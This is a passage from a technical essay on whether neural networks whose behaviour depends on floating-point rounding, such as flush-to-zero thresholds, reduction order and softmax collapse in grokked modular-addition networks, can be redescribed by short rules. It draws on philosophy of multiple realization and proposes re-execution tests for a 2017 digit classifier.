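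Shapiro also argued that if two devices differ in the properties that matter for their function, they may have so little in common that putting them in one category teaches us almost nothing. The row for S = 1.5 shows the problem, because the two networks agree when each input is 0 or 1 but disagree for some inputs in between. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a related objection in 1999, that people who claim multiple realization often describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes one mental state seem to have many realizations. To compare two networks fairly, one must first fix the inputs and the accepted error.

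The mechanism can be described as underflow or as a threshold, and David Lewis's reply to Putnam helps to reconcile the two descriptions. Lewis argued in 1969 that identities between mental and physical states hold within a domain, so pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Other philosophers gave the example of temperature, which in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules but in a vacuum is something else. Similarly, the threshold is underflow in Foerster's program and would be a comparison instruction in the rewritten one.

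Computer scientists have not found a definition that settles when two programs are the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) describes the two standard choices, which are to require the same outputs or to require identical code. The first is too loose, because it equates a fast method with a brute-force search, and the second is too strict. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), an earlier paper with the same main title, argues that no equivalence relation between programs captures what people mean by an algorithm, partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular pairs of programs.

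Causal abstraction measures how closely an algorithm matches a network, so the question doesn't need a yes or no answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one such measure, the proportion of interchange interventions that have the same effect in both. Pîslar and Magliacane (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found that applying an algorithm to fewer inputs can often make it more faithful. By this kind of measure, real-number arithmetic describes most float32 networks almost perfectly, but it describes Foerster's network badly because many of that network's units are probably in the dead zone for a typical image.

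### Where no short rule may exist

The description can always include the arithmetic. A programmer can replace every addition with "add, then round to float32" and obtain a function that any computer can reproduce. But this description contains all of float32 arithmetic and explains very little. Redescribing a mechanism is informative only if the substitute is short, like T.

Reduction order is a difficult case because its effect on a sum can't be expressed as a function of the exact total. In float32, adding 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ from left to right gives 1, but adding 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ and 1 gives 1 + 2⁻²³. The exact total is the same in both cases, so no activation function applied to it could return both results. A substitute would have to take the separate products as inputs and specify the order of addition.

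Park and colleagues define a reduction order as a way of summing terms by repeatedly replacing two of them with their rounded sum. For the 512 products that enter a second-layer unit in Foerster's network, there are more than 10¹³⁰⁰ ways to group the additions, even if a + b and b + a count as the same.

A single order of addition can still have a short description, such as "add neighbouring pairs until one number is left". But the software may choose a different order on another processor or for a different batch size. The output then depends on more than the input, and an exact description would have to include how many other requests arrived at the same time. If a network's ability depended on one order, the network could lose or regain that ability as the load on the server changed.

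Operations with different flush settings cause a similar problem. Foerster's network is a favourable case because its matrix multiplication keeps subnormals, so a single threshold can act on each complete sum. Suppose instead that the matrix multiplication might flush subnormals, and that a unit receives products of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3 on the scale where the threshold is 1/2.

| What the matrix multiplication does | Order 0.6, 0.3, −0.3 | Order 0.6, −0.3, 0.3 |
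|---|---|---|
| Keeps subnormals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flushes each product, then adds | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flushes the running total after each fused multiply-add | 0.6 | 0 |

A fused multiply-add computes a product and adds it to the running total, rounding only once. In the last row, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 falls into the dead zone and becomes 0, and so does the 0.3 that follows. If the machine flushes each product separately, the substitute is still short, because it only has to apply T to every product before adding. If the machine flushes running totals, the substitute must also specify the order of the additions. So knowing that a program uses flush-to-zero is not enough to write down the function it computes.

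Compiler simplification is easier to handle once someone has noticed it. If a compiler is free to cancel the two constants in R, the same source code can produce either a staircase or a straight line. Replacing the expression with an explicit rounding function removes the ambiguity, but the author must first inspect the compiled program to find out which function the trained network used. If the compiler simplified only some copies of the expression, the substitute must specify which ones.

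Failure to find a short rule doesn't prove that none exists, because researchers may be describing the network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes an example unrelated to rounding. Earlier researchers had applied the form of Fourier analysis suited to addition to networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, and concluded that the networks used nearly all possible frequencies and had no simple algorithm.

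The 2026 paper uses the form suited to multiplication to analyse a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, and finds that only a few frequencies matter. The network replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their logarithms. With base 3, for example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸ modulo 113, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. An apparently irregular rounding effect might also have a short description.

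### When the arithmetic affected only training

Softmax collapse doesn't require a threshold or any other substitute in the finished network. Prieto and colleagues showed that the precision of the softmax during training affected how far networks generalized. But the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition shows that a finished network's computation can depend very little on rounding.

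*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets the algorithm out in steps. For each of a few frequencies k, let ω = 2πk/113.

1. The network converts a and b into cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb.
2. It combines them into cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb, and into the matching expression for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc, and adds the results for all the frequencies.

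Each cosine equals 1 when c is the correct remainder, so that answer gets the highest score. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the weights and activations and by removing individual frequencies.

These steps are trigonometric identities, which hold exactly for real numbers. Rounding can only introduce errors, and using several frequencies leaves a wide margin for them. With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answers 0.9985, which bf16 rounds to 1. With five equally weighted frequencies, such as 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, so errors of less than 1% could not change which answer scores highest.

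A network like this should therefore give almost the same answers in float32, float64 and probably bf16. The number format determined whether training reached this mechanism, but that doesn't make the mechanism floating-point computation, because the weights carry out trigonometry.

Training can, however, leave a network more sensitive to its arithmetic. Softmax collapse can add a large negative number to every logit, and bf16 may then round the two highest logits to the same value. Changing the arithmetic could change the answer, even though the network does not rely on rounding.

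It is also unclear how many grokked networks use the trigonometric algorithm. There is only suggestive evidence that the networks Prieto and colleagues trained without weight decay use it.

A similar threshold argument applies to training. In float64, a programmer could imitate float32 collapse by setting the correct logit's gradient to zero whenever the logit margin exceeds 16.6. The imitation would not be exact, because float32 rounding already distorts the gradient just below the threshold. If generalization under this rule stopped where it stops in float32, the rule would explain the effect, and the number format would matter only because it produces the rule. Prieto and colleagues' experiment with the correct logit is close to this, but it also enlarged the gradients for the wrong answers.

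### A procedure for the 2017 network

Foerster's classifier is a good subject for a re-execution test because the explanation makes precise predictions. OpenAI's post reports no such test, so the runs below are proposals. The experimenter would first retrain the network with evolution strategies and confirm that it classifies about 97% of the test images correctly under the original settings. The experimenter would then freeze the weights and run them in three other ways.

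| Run | Prediction | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Float32 with subnormals kept in every operation | Accuracy falls to that of a linear classifier or lower | Something other than flush-to-zero supplies the nonlinearity |
| Float64 with no other change | Nearly the same outputs as the run with subnormals | Remaining float32 rounding matters, or part of the program still runs in float32 |
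| Float64 with an explicit threshold at 1/2 | The original outputs return almost exactly | The threshold is in the wrong place, or T is the wrong function |

If accuracy fell in both runs without a threshold, the trained network's function would depend on flush-to-zero. Flushing partial sums inside the matrix multiplication could cause the same fall, however, so this result alone would not show that T is the right description. The run with the explicit threshold tests whether T is right. If that run restored the original outputs, the network would need a threshold but would not need underflow to provide it.

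On the scale of ordinary activations, the threshold has to apply to the output of the first layer and to the biases and complete sums of the second and third layers. If the program keeps the division by 2¹²⁵, the threshold in the stored numbers is 2⁻¹²⁶.

Some flush settings also treat subnormal inputs as zero, which could cause a mismatch. If TensorFlow's addition did this, it would treat a matrix product of 0.4 as zero, and adding a bias of 0.7 would give 0.7 instead of 1.1. The second layer would then compute T(T(m) + T(b)) instead of T(m + T(b)), where m is the matrix product and b is the bias. Running both versions would show which one matches.

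The experimenter should compare the ten scores for every image and the activations in each layer, not just accuracy, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. A few differences are likely even if T is right, because a sum just below 1/2 in float32 may be just above it in float64. As a rough estimate, if the sums differed by a millionth, a unit would cross the threshold in about ten of the 10,000 test images. Most of these crossings would probably not change the label.

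Interchange interventions would provide a further check. The experimenter could run both networks on one image while replacing half of the first layer's values with those from another image. If the two networks' scores still matched across many pairs of images, the explicit threshold would be a good description of the network's internal steps too.

### How the cases compare

In this table, "tested" means that someone ran the comparison or a close equivalent. "Derived" means that the answer follows from the code or the mathematics but nobody has reported checking it on the network. The column on substitutes is for a short rule that would reproduce the effect on other hardware.

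| Case | Does re-execution change the function? | Does retraining change the outcome? | Is there a compact substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 digit classifier | Yes (derived) | Yes, it would stay close to a linear classifier (derived) | Threshold at 1/2 (derived) |
| grad1 networks | Yes, MNIST accuracy fell from 97% to 39% (tested) | Yes, 97% with rounding and 82% without (tested) | Stored table of outputs (tested) |
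| Integer language model | Unknown | Unknown | Written rules for rounding and clipping (derived) |
| Three-bit detector made of additions | Yes (derived) | Unknown | 4 when x = 3, otherwise 0 (derived) |
| Modular addition with softmax collapse | Hardly at all (derived) | Yes, generalization stops at a different point (tested) | None needed in the finished network; a gradient cut-off in training (derived) |
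| Networks with late Slingshot spikes | Unknown | Yes, a float64 loss removes the spikes (tested) | Unknown |
| GPT-2 with Flash Attention in bf16 | Unknown | Yes, more precise sums prevent the failure (tested) | Unknown |
| Small transformer with one thread or four | Unknown | Yes for some seeds, with no clear change in the overall rate (tested) | Unknown |
| Language models run in bf16 | The text often changes (tested); loss of a capability is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

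The retraining entry for grad1 relies on Murphy's network with no activation function. Without rounding, grad1 only multiplies its input by a constant, so training that network is nearly equivalent to retraining in exact arithmetic. The substitute is a table of 65,536 outputs, which is small for a computer but too long for a reader to take in. The pattern of two alternating slopes is a much shorter description, but Murphy didn't test a network that used it.
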